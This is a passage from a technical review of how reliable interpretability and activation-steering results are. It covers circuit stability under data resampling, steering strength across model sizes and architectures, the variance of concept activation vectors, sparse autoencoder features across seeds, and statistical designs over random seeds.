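They then resampled the data 100 times with replacement, so some examples appeared repeatedly and others not at all, and searched for a circuit each time. The mean Jaccard index was 0.56; at that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The mean combines quite different results for three tasks: predicting the recipient's name, a later year than the one in the prompt, and a verb that agrees with its subject.

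| Model | Names | Years | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | n/a | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The perfect score comes from a circuit with only one edge. Without it, the average falls to 0.50.

Overlap was higher with newly generated datasets (0.79) or reworded prompts (0.80) than with resampling, which is surprising because resampling seems like the milder change. This may be because a resampled dataset leaves out about 37% of the original examples and so contains less information. The outputs of the resampled circuits also differed from the full model's on an average of 44% of inputs, so many of these circuits were poor explanations of the behaviour, whether or not they were stable.

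### Different settings, different circuits

Changing the method could alter the circuit more than changing the data. On the years task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found a 28-edge circuit when they replaced activations with their average over the dataset and summed the scores across inputs. Using activations from corrupted prompts instead gave a 16-edge circuit, and the Jaccard index between the two circuits was 0.57. Since 16/28 = 0.57, the larger circuit must contain every edge of the smaller one, so changing the replacement method removed edges without adding any.

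Also taking the median of the scores instead of their sum gave a 10-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the 28-edge one, for an index of 0.09. Both circuits agreed with the full model on about 80% of inputs, so this measure gives little reason to prefer either. On the names task, two fast scoring methods gave circuits with only one edge in common, for an index of 0.07, but both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs.

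Across 330 circuits found for GPT-2 small on the years task, with many settings varied at once, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared, so the selections are not arbitrary. The most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits, while about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%. The circuits may share a stable core of edges while others vary from circuit to circuit. The Jaccard index would not show this, because it counts every edge equally.

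The amount of noise also matters. When Méloux and colleagues varied its amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, the selected edges changed. The overlap between circuits was most variable at an amplitude of about 0.2. Noise of that size might make the model answer wrongly on some inputs but not others. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a model can still give the correct answer with slightly less noise than causal tracing originally used. The strength problem from the previous section therefore also applies whenever researchers corrupt a prompt with noise.

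Méloux and colleagues note that they tested only three small models, two of them versions of the same Llama model, on three tasks with fairly rigid rules. Their circuits all came from edge attribution patching and its variants, and they computed exact effects only for GPT-2 small on two tasks. They expect similar problems with other methods, which also require combining scores from a finite dataset and choosing a cutoff. They add that the instability doesn't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, since small samples or approximation errors could cause some of it. They recommend reporting how much a circuit changes under resampling.

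### From an effect to a location

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a concept is located in one particular layer or circuit, and fit better with a claim about a region under a particular comparison. For example, one might report that restoring layers 13 to 17 at the last token of a landmark's name raises the probability of "Paris" relative to "Rome". Shortening this to "the model stores the landmark at layer 15" leaves out the window, the token, the corrupted prompt, the direction of the patch and the measure, and changing any of these could change the result.

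The wording of a fact can also affect which layer causal tracing identifies. In a small case study, *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) ran causal tracing on three sentences in GPT-2 XL that all lead from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". The strongest effects were at layers 12, 16 and 20. In the paper's other examples, the strongest layer varied in a similar way but tended to fall in the same part of the model, so tracing may identify a region more reliably than a layer.

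A location may also change if the model is trained further. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits during fine-tuning and found large shifts even for tasks the model already performed well. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs. A researcher who finds a concept's circuit in a base model therefore needs to repeat the search before making the same claim about a fine-tuned version.

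## Do results carry over to other architectures and model sizes?

To compare a concept across two models, researchers have to decide what counts as the same intervention in both. Using the same layer number and α isn't enough. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) steers two Gemma models at layer 20, to match earlier work, but layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one.

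In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu and colleagues show how such choices can create an apparent effect of model size. They studied 17 models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

### Steering that seems to improve with size

The vector for each concept, such as Paris, was the difference between the model's mean activations on sentences about the concept and on neutral sentences. In the simplest version of the experiment, the raw vector was added at a fixed layer with a fixed coefficient while the model processed neutral prompts, and the effect was measured by the probability of the first token of the concept's name. Across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect rose with every increase in size. Someone who ran only this version could have reported that steerability emerges as models grow.

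But the same coefficient produced interventions of different relative sizes, because the relative length of the raw vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across these models.

The corrected version rescales each vector to a chosen fraction c of the activation's length. It also measures a contrast, which is the log-probability of words for the target concept (Paris, Eiffel) minus that of words for a similar concept (Tokyo). A concept passes if its own vector raises the contrast, the other concept's vector lowers it, and random vectors do neither. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength using 18 of their 24 concepts and measured the effect on the other six, repeating this until they had tested every concept.

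| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed point | Pass rate, held-out point | Effect, held-out point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | +9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | +17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | +6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | +13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | +13.1 |

The fixed point was two thirds of the way through the model, with c = 1. The pass rates there appear to come from only eight concepts, so a single concept changes a rate by 0.125. They seem to collapse in the larger models, nearly the opposite of the first result, but Wu and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns point by point.

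With held-out selection, every model's best layer was about 0.8 of the way through the network. This was the deepest of the three layers tested, so the true optimum could be deeper. A late optimum would also be expected if the vector works partly by directly raising the scores of the concept's words, as in Billa's experiments.

### Why size may still matter

At the held-out points, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about 4.5 doublings, so the interval is consistent with a total change anywhere from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3, compared with an average effect of about 12. Wu and colleagues describe the test as underpowered and estimate that ruling out a slope of +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

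Even this interval is probably too narrow for a claim about size in general. Wu and colleagues computed it by resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it reflects how the slope might change with other concepts but not with other models. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, +0.30, with an interval of about −3.7 to +4.3. The averages vary too much to detect a moderate trend with only five models. The models also come from separate training runs, so even a clear trend could be due to differences in data or training.

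Steering also worked in the five models with 24 billion parameters or more, which Wu and colleagues tested on a coarser grid. Gemma-2-27B showed a larger effect than Llama-3.1-70B (+22.9 versus +4.5) but had a lower pass rate (0.54 versus 0.62), so which model looks more steerable depends on the measure.

### Which choice created the trend?

To find the cause, Wu and colleagues tested all four combinations of raw or rescaled vectors with a fixed or held-out operating point, keeping the same log-probability contrast and 24 concepts. None of the combinations showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 with raw vectors at a fixed point (interval −0.02 to +0.62) and +0.31 with rescaled vectors at a held-out point (interval −2.87 to +4.05).

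They conclude that the original trend needed the raw units, the first-token probability and the fixed operating point together, and that correcting any one of them removes it. The experiment supports only part of this, because all four combinations use the new measure. None of them corrects just the units or just the operating point while keeping the first-token probability. The trend does lose significance when only the measure changes, but the interval starts at −0.02, so it barely includes zero, and also correcting the units and the operating point did not lower the slope.

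The mismatch in units may have contributed little to the trend. The vectors' relative length doesn't rise steadily with model size, so it can't explain a steady rise by itself. The measure seems a more likely cause. Probabilities near 0 change very little, so the effect would appear to grow if larger models already gave "Paris" a higher probability after these prompts. Wu and colleagues could check this by reporting the starting probabilities.

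### Single neurons and whole directions

Wu and colleagues also tried clamping the single MLP neuron that responded most selectively to a concept. This made the output worse without introducing the concept, whereas adding the whole direction did introduce it. When they added the Paris direction at c = 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, a story about a woman looking out at her garden became one about a "charming Parisian street".

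Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from picking the best of thousands. In one model, the gap between a neuron's responses to its concept and to other text was about 6 standard deviations on the data used to choose the neuron, but about 2 on new data. The most selective neuron also isn't necessarily the one that most influences the output, so another neuron might have worked better.

At a steering strength of c = 0.35, the Paris story turned into repetitions of "Parisian". The grid for choosing the operating point ran from 0.25 to 4, so most of its strengths were above 0.35. The finding that steering works at every model size is therefore about word scores after short prompts, and the same settings might not produce readable text.

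### Other comparisons of size

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* that steering refusal became less effective as model size increased from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. By contrast, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained by gradient descent worked better in larger Gemma models.

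*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) suggests how a fixed coefficient could mislead in such comparisons. In its plots of effect against strength, the curve for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model looked like the curve for the 8-billion one stretched sideways. Both reached the same peak, but the larger model needed a higher coefficient to get there, so a test at one moderate coefficient would have made it look less steerable. It is unclear whether this explains the Llama 2 result, since the models and behaviours differ.

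### Three methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest replication. It tests three methods on up to 36 transformers from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods change activations to make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without showing it any examples. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts with examples, and the experimenter adds it to the model's activations on a prompt without them. A task vector is the activation at one layer on a prompt with examples, and it replaces the whole activation at that layer on a prompt without them.

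Da Silva and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with the model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached half of the five-example accuracy, and how many reached 90%.

| Method | Reached 50% | Reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

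Searching over the layer, the strength and the number of heads more than doubled the success rate at the 90% level, so many of the failures came from settings that didn't suit the model. But 48% of the combinations still fell short of that level. Da Silva and colleagues kept the best score among all the settings, which favours the methods, so the true failure rates are probably higher.

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. The number of heads needed also varied. When Mistral 7B had to name the capitals of countries, function vectors had no effect until they included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and they kept improving up to 512. The original method uses a handful of heads, on the assumption that a few of them carry the task.

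The remaining method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the word probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier one, without editing activations. The original results covered only the first Llama models. On a test of truthfulness, DoLa raised accuracy in 2 of 10 models, left it unchanged in 5 and lowered it in 3. Pythia, one of the two models that improved, got worse on a second test.

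Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary, context length and other features, but found no pattern. The models also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison couldn't have isolated the effect of any one feature.

### Coefficients that break Llama but not Gemma

Models can also differ greatly in how strongly they can be steered before their output degrades. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models to write training examples in 11 languages. The Llama models often produced repetitive or empty text toward the upper end of the range α = 1 to 4, while the Gemma models remained stable at α = 100. Cegin and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's architecture, including a cap on its output scores, and to its longer activation vectors.

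Activation length alone may explain it. Bhandari and Wade (2026) report in *Steering Under Compression* that activations have an average length of 9.4 at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and 403.3 at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. Cegin and colleagues steered a layer next to each of these, using language-identity vectors of length 1, so dividing α by these averages gives the approximate strength of the steering relative to the activations.

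| Model | α | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.11, 0.21, 0.32, 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.19, 0.25 |

Gemma's strongest push was therefore smaller relative to its activations than Llama's at α = 3. The figures are consistent with the Paris story, where a Llama model was fluent at 0.2 and repetitive at 0.35. The calculation is rough because the lengths come from different prompts, and it doesn't cover the second kind of vector that Cegin and colleagues used. A direct test would steer Gemma at α ≈ 170, which is equivalent to Llama's α = 4. If Gemma still wrote coherent text, its architecture would be the better explanation.

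Results from other models fit the same account. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) used α = 2 in a Llama model and α = 60 in a Qwen model to match the relative strength, and the effects were qualitatively the same. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needed coefficients of 8–14 in Llama and 200–1,200 in Gemma, and attributes the gap mainly to differences in the length of the original vectors. But its formula rescales every vector to length α, so those differences can't be the cause. The gap could instead arise because Gemma's activations are longer.

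Interventions with the same relative strength can still disturb activations by different amounts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that activation lengths vary much more between prompts in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. An α based on the average length therefore disturbs some of Gemma's activations much more than others. They also turned activations toward a concept by a fixed amount and varied only their length. At high strengths, making the activations 20% longer improved the model's predictions of ordinary text (perplexity fell by up to a factor of 1.8) and barely changed the effect on the concept.

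### Recurrent networks and image generators

Most of this evidence comes from transformers that generate text. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested steering in Mamba and RWKV. These are recurrent networks, which carry a compressed summary of the text, called the state, from one token to the next instead of looking back at every earlier token. Steering worked best at the middle layers, both in these networks and in the transformers used for comparison. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in a transformer of similar size. RWKV's responses to steering were often smaller than those of a Llama 2 model, but more consistent.

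In recurrent networks, one can also intervene on the recurrent state, which transformers lack. Paulo and colleagues computed a difference of means for the state and added it to the state, which changed behaviour too. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

The choice of layer matters in these networks as well. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) steered seven state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, and raised their benchmark scores by 8% on average. In Mamba itself, the same kind of intervention preserved accuracy at layer 20 and lowered it at the other layers tested. Mamba may differ most from transformers in its late layers. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational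 Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) tested whether different models represent the same inputs as most similar. Three quarters of the way through the network, Mamba matched four transformers about as closely as they matched each other, but it matched them much less closely at the final layer. Billa's measure of when an answer becomes readable follows a similar pattern in Mamba, RWKV and transformers, but Billa steered only the transformers.

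In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) steered three transformers that generate both images and text. They built vectors for concepts such as happiness from pairs of edited images, then scored from 0 to 1 how reliably a judge could see the concept in new images. At the middle layers, the score was 0.83 in UniAR but only 0.44 and 0.43 in the other two models. In those two, vectors built from text often steered images better than vectors built from images did. The best layers for steering text with image vectors were early in UniAR and late in the other two.

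Zeng and colleagues chose the range of strengths separately for each model, so a mismatch in units probably doesn't explain these gaps. They suspect the gaps come from how the models encode images. UniAR's encoder learned to match images with language, while the others learned to reconstruct pixels. This remains a guess, because there are only three models and they also differ in size and training.

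### Units, sites or internal organisation

When two models give different results, there are at least three possible reasons, and each predicts something different.

| Reason | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Different units | The curves of effect against strength line up after rescaling |
| Different best sites | The effects differ at a shared layer, but are similar at each model's own best site on held-out data |
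| Different internal organisation | A gap remains after calibrating the strength and searching over layers, tokens and directions |

Different units would produce the stretched Llama 3 curve. Swapping a concept's value between inputs can provide a further check, because it has no coefficient to set. If swaps work equally well in two models but adding a vector at the same α doesn't, different units are the likelier explanation.

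The best site often seems to differ between models. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) changed the output language of seven models from four families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. This worked in every model, but the effective layers depended on the model, its size, the language pair and the direction of the change. In a 24-layer Qwen model, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17–23, while steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range. At layer 18, steering from English to Chinese produced text that was 99% Chinese characters, compared with 3% for a random vector of the same length. Someone who compared models at one layer and in one direction could easily mistake a difference in the best site for a difference in ability.

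Different internal organisation is the hardest of the three to establish. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models answers from outside sources, such as a calculator that wrongly reports 4 × 28 + 15 as 137. They could read from a Llama model's activations whether it represented the answer as valid, but steering along the direction for validity hardly changed whether the model used the answer. Steering a Gemma model along the corresponding direction did change whether it used the answer. The validity representation may affect Gemma's decision but not Llama's, although a poorly chosen layer or direction in Llama could produce the same result.

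Evidence that doesn't involve steering can help, because it avoids the problem of steering strength. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond most to numbers in the middle of a range. These made up 13–43% of the well-tuned number neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but at most 10% in the Qwen models. This looks like a real difference between families, but it also depends on the method, because the researchers found no mid-range neurons in any family when they selected neurons by their linear correlation with the number.

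To attribute a remaining gap to architecture or size, researchers would need models that differ in little else. Paulo and colleagues come closest to this by comparing Mamba with a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

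## How much do results vary with random seeds and sampled data?

Comparing Mamba with a similar transformer trained on the same text involves only one training run of each. Two networks with the same architecture can also differ, because their initial weights are random and the training data comes in a random order. A difference between architectures is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much training runs of each architecture differ.

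Chance enters an experiment on concepts in five places, including training. Researchers measure the effect of each by repeating a different step, so the resulting spreads have different meanings.

| Source of randomness | Step to repeat | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the network | Train it again with a new seed | Would another network trained the same way respond the same way? |
| Examples behind the concept vector | Draw new examples and recompute the vector | Does the result depend on these particular examples? |
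| Training of a feature dictionary | Retrain the sparse autoencoder on the same activations | Would another dictionary contain a direction with the same effect? |
| Sampling of generated text | Generate the text again | Would the same model do the same thing on another attempt? |
| Test inputs | Test on other inputs | Does the effect hold for other inputs of this kind? |

A reported spread such as "±0.03 over seeds" covers only what the researchers varied. If they kept the network and the vector fixed and generated the text ten times, a small spread is no evidence that another network would respond the same way.

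### The examples behind a concept vector

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied how much a CAV depends on its random examples. Labelled examples of a concept are scarce (about 50 for a typical concept in one widely used image collection), while random images are plentiful. So they kept the concept examples fixed, drew N new random examples each time, and measured the CAV's variability as the sum of the variances of its coordinates.

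For a difference of means, the calculation is short. Only the mean activation on the random examples changes between draws. The variance of a mean of N independent examples is the variance of a single example divided by N, so

variability = T/N

where T is the total variance of the activations of random examples. If T = 600, the variability is 20 with 30 random examples and 2 with 300.

Logistic regression has no such formula, but Wenkmann and Garreau prove that its variance also falls as 1/N. Training stops where the gradient of the loss is zero, and that gradient depends on averages over the random examples. An average over N examples fluctuates in proportion to 1/√N. Near the solution, a small shift in the averages moves the fitted vector proportionally, so the vector also fluctuates in proportion to 1/√N and its variance is proportional to 1/N. The proof assumes, among other things, that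 the vector converges to some limit as N grows.

That limit still depends on the concept examples. If they were also drawn at random, the variability of a difference of means would be T₊/n + T/N, where T₊ is the variance of the concept activations and n is the number of concept examples. With T₊ = T = 600 and n = 50, using 50 random examples gives 12 + 12 = 24. Using 5,000 gives 12.12, so a hundred times as many random images only roughly halves the variability. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the vectors became more stable as the number of concept examples increased.

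### Does the TCAV score settle at the same rate?

The sensitivity S of a single image follows the same 1/N rate as the CAV, because S is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient. However, the TCAV score uses only the sign of S, which can keep flipping even as S becomes quite precise.

Suppose an image's true sensitivity is 0.05 and the estimate from N random examples has a standard deviation of 1/√N. The estimate has the wrong sign 40% of the time with 25 examples and 31% of the time with 100. Going from 25 to 100 examples reduces the variance of the estimate by 75%, but the variance of its sign by only 11%. If the true sensitivity were 0.5, the estimate would have the right sign more than 99% of the time with 25 examples.

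Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, text, and tables of personal data, and on models that combine images with text. For each of several numbers of examples N, from 10 to 300, they computed 50 vectors, and they fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variance. If the variance fell exactly as 1/N, b would be zero, and going from 10 to 300 examples would divide the variance by 30. The table gives the reduction in variance implied by their fitted curves for one block of layers in ResNet-50.

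| How the vector is computed | Vector's variance divided by | TCAV score's variance divided by | Standard deviation of the score at N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 21 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

The score stabilizes more slowly than the vector, but the vector follows the 1/N rule closely only when it is computed as a difference of means. With the hinge-loss classifier, the default in the original TCAV software, the vector hardly becomes more stable as N grows. Images with sensitivities near zero can't explain this, because the variation is already present in the vector. The classifier's training may add its own randomness.

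Wenkmann and Garreau describe the variance of the TCAV score as roughly constant in most settings, and attribute this to inputs on or near the point where S changes sign. Their fits are more mixed. At one layer of a BERT sentiment classifier, the variance of the score from a difference of means fell almost exactly as 1/N, while the score from logistic regression still had a standard deviation of about 0.15 with 300 examples. A plateau may also be temporary, because the sign of S will eventually settle for an input that is close to the boundary but not on it. For an input exactly on the boundary, the sign will keep flipping however large N gets.

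Their practical advice depends on what the researcher needs. For a stable vector, they recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples into several sets, computing a score from each, and averaging the scores. The fitted curve shows when dividing them helps. With R random examples in s sets, each set has R/s examples, so the variance of the average is

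(as/R + b)/s = a/R + b/s

Only the second term depends on s. For logistic regression in the table, if the curve holds that far, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.037 with one set of 2,000 examples and 0.009 with 20 sets of 100. If b is zero, as it nearly was for the difference of means in BERT, dividing the examples into several sets does not reduce the standard deviation.

Averaging can also introduce a bias. An image with a slightly positive sensitivity counts fully toward the score when the vector is precise, but it counts in only 60% of the sets when each set is small. The average can therefore be very repeatable and still differ from the score a precise vector would give.

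### Stable vectors that point the wrong way

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared CAVs from classifiers with what they call pattern-based CAVs. Instead of separating the two groups, a pattern-based CAV records how each coordinate of the activation changes with the concept label t:

v = cov(activation, t) / var(t)

When the label has only two values, this is the difference of means.

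A two-dimensional test used points drawn from two round clusters centred at (0, 1) and (5, 1), so the concept direction is horizontal. With different random seeds, and therefore different points, the vector from a support vector machine changed direction, while the pattern-based one stayed close to horizontal. The support vector machine depends only on the few points nearest the boundary, whereas the pattern-based vector is based on means, which use all the points. Pattern-based vectors also vary with the sample, since the T/N formula applies to them too, but in this test the variation was small.

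More data would reduce the sampling variation of both vectors, but it wouldn't fix a second problem that Pahde and colleagues found with classifiers. Suppose the concept changes only the first coordinate, and both coordinates also contain unrelated noise with a correlation of 0.8. A classifier can use the second coordinate to cancel some of the noise in the first. With equal noise variances and unlimited data, logistic regression would always converge to the direction (1, −0.8), which is 39° from the concept's direction, (1, 0). The difference of means would converge to (1, 0), as long as nothing else differs between the two groups.

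Pattern-based vectors also matched the true change in activations better than classifier vectors in image classifiers when researchers had added the concept to the images themselves, for example by putting a timestamp on photographs of skin. This held at all 13 convolutional layers of one network, although the classifier vectors separated the images better. A small spread between repeated CAVs is therefore not enough to establish that they represent the intended concept.

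### Retrained feature dictionaries

Researchers who steer with a sparse autoencoder choose a direction from a learned dictionary, such as the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of these dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They matched features between the two dictionaries one to one, maximizing the overall similarity of the paired directions. They did this once for the directions that detect features and once for the directions that write them back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

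By this standard, two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Overlap was also lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features for each token.

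Features vary widely in how reliably they reappear when a dictionary is retrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them and 10% in at most 5%. This average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the models differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that write features back into the model. Removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

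Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region. Two dictionaries can cover the same plane of activations with different directions, just as you can describe any point on a sheet of paper using two arrows at right angles or the same arrows turned by 30°. The unstable features from one seed spanned nearly the same space as those from another. In synthetic data where 20 true features lay in a single plane, the learned versions of those features reappeared about 25% of the time, while features outside the plane almost always reappeared.

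### Does removing the matching feature have the same effect?

Two features can have similar directions and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the interventions themselves in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature using one dictionary, removed its match using another, and compared the changes δ₁ and δ₂ in the encoder's output:

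error = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second removal with exactly half the effect of the first, in the same direction, would barely pass.

| Encoder and layer | Features per dictionary | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

No pairs passed when the second dictionary had random directions, so the agreement isn't due to a lenient test. The two rows for DINOv2 at layer 11 suggest that halving the dictionary makes removals much more reproducible, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding about size.

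To see how well-matched directions can fail, consider the changes at the edited layer. For those, the error works out as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely the features' strengths agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c = 0.95 and r = 1 but ρ = 0.7, the error is 0.67, and the pair fails despite its nearly identical directions. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions failed the output test.

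Li also tried replacing a missing match with a weighted combination of features from the second dictionary. This worked for very few pairs, though one might expect it to work if the dictionaries only described the same region in different ways. Two dictionaries can span the same region without having features that activate on the same inputs. It would be worth testing whether removing the whole shared region has a more repeatable effect than removing one feature.

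The choice of test images affected the results far less than the choice of dictionary did. When Li repeated the test on 500 new images, the number of passing pairs at layer 6 rose from 304 to 316 out of 2,560.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make dictionaries trained from different seeds agree by penalising large weights during training. On a small Pythia model, the share of active features that recurred between seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering success rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%, which is hard to distinguish from 6.3%. The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary's features, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary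 would give much of the benefit.

### Sampled text and random controls

When a model generates text by random sampling, a steering effect can look large after a few runs and then shrink as more are added. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) steered an agent and counted how many of 171 security subtasks it solved, repeating the runs with different sampling seeds. One vector added at layer 15 appeared to raise the score by 3.4 percentage points with three seeds and 2.3 with ten. At layer 21, the apparent gain was 6.4 points with one seed, 2.9 with three, 1.4 with five and 2.1 with ten.

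The unsteered agent's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds. If the steered scores vary as much, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of

2.4 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.07

A gain of 2.1 points is therefore just under two standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points would require about 23 runs with steering and 23 without.

Selection probably inflated the early figures. The first screen covered 29 conditions, many with only one run each. Even if none had any effect, the best of 29 single runs would be about five points above the unsteered average. Rerunning the most promising conditions with new seeds removes this bias, provided the new average excludes the runs used to choose them.

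Random controls also need repeating. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares removing selected attention heads with removing the same number of random heads from each layer. The original control used one random set, so the paper repeats it with eight more. In OLMo 1B, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, and the original set was typical. In Pythia 1B, the control's result depended mostly on which heads the seed selected. The paper recommends using at least five random sets when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

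### Retrained networks

Varying the seed used to train the network takes the most compute. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides copies of BERT trained with different seeds, and *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. In the Pythia runs, the seed changes the initial weights and the order of the data, but not the architecture or the text (*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, 2026).

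*PolyPythias* reports that performance, internal representations and training dynamics were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Models with similar overall performance can still give different answers to individual inputs. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites a finding that changing only the fine-tuning seed altered about 8% of a model's predictions on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. If two classifiers rate the same review differently, an accurate explanation of one rating can't also be accurate for the other.

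*The MultiBERTs* also describes how to estimate an intervention's average effect over seeds, including the uncertainty from both the seeds and the test examples. Its interventions are changes such as extra training on another task, but the same design would work for interventions on a concept. One would measure each network's output with and without the change, then average the differences.

To compare networks trained from different random seeds, a researcher would have to rebuild the concept vector for each one. Two training runs can store the same information along different axes, so adding one network's vector to another network's activations would be a different intervention. The best layer may also differ between networks. Repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, tests whether the method gives the same explanation for networks trained in the same way. Keeping the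 layer fixed tests the narrower claim that the concept has a similar effect at that layer in each network.

### Why more test inputs can't replace more networks

Suppose we train three classifiers that differ only in their random seeds. For each classifier, we measure how much improving the service raises the predicted star ratings of two reviews.

| Classifier | First review | Second review | Average |
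|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The overall average is 0.7. The variance of the six effects around it is 0.10, which splits exactly into two parts:

- **Between classifiers:** the three averages differ from 0.7 by −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so their variance is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06.
- **Between reviews:** each effect differs from its own classifier's average by 0.2, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04.

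Now treat these as the true variances for all classifiers and reviews of this kind. Each measured effect is then the overall mean, plus a deviation for the classifier, plus a deviation for the review. Averaging over many reviews makes the review deviations cancel. The classifier's deviation is the same in every term, so it stays in the average however many reviews we add. With K classifiers and n new reviews for each, the variance of the estimated mean is

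0.06/K + 0.04/(Kn)

| Classifiers | Reviews for each | Variance of the estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0640 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0600 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0064 | 0.08 |

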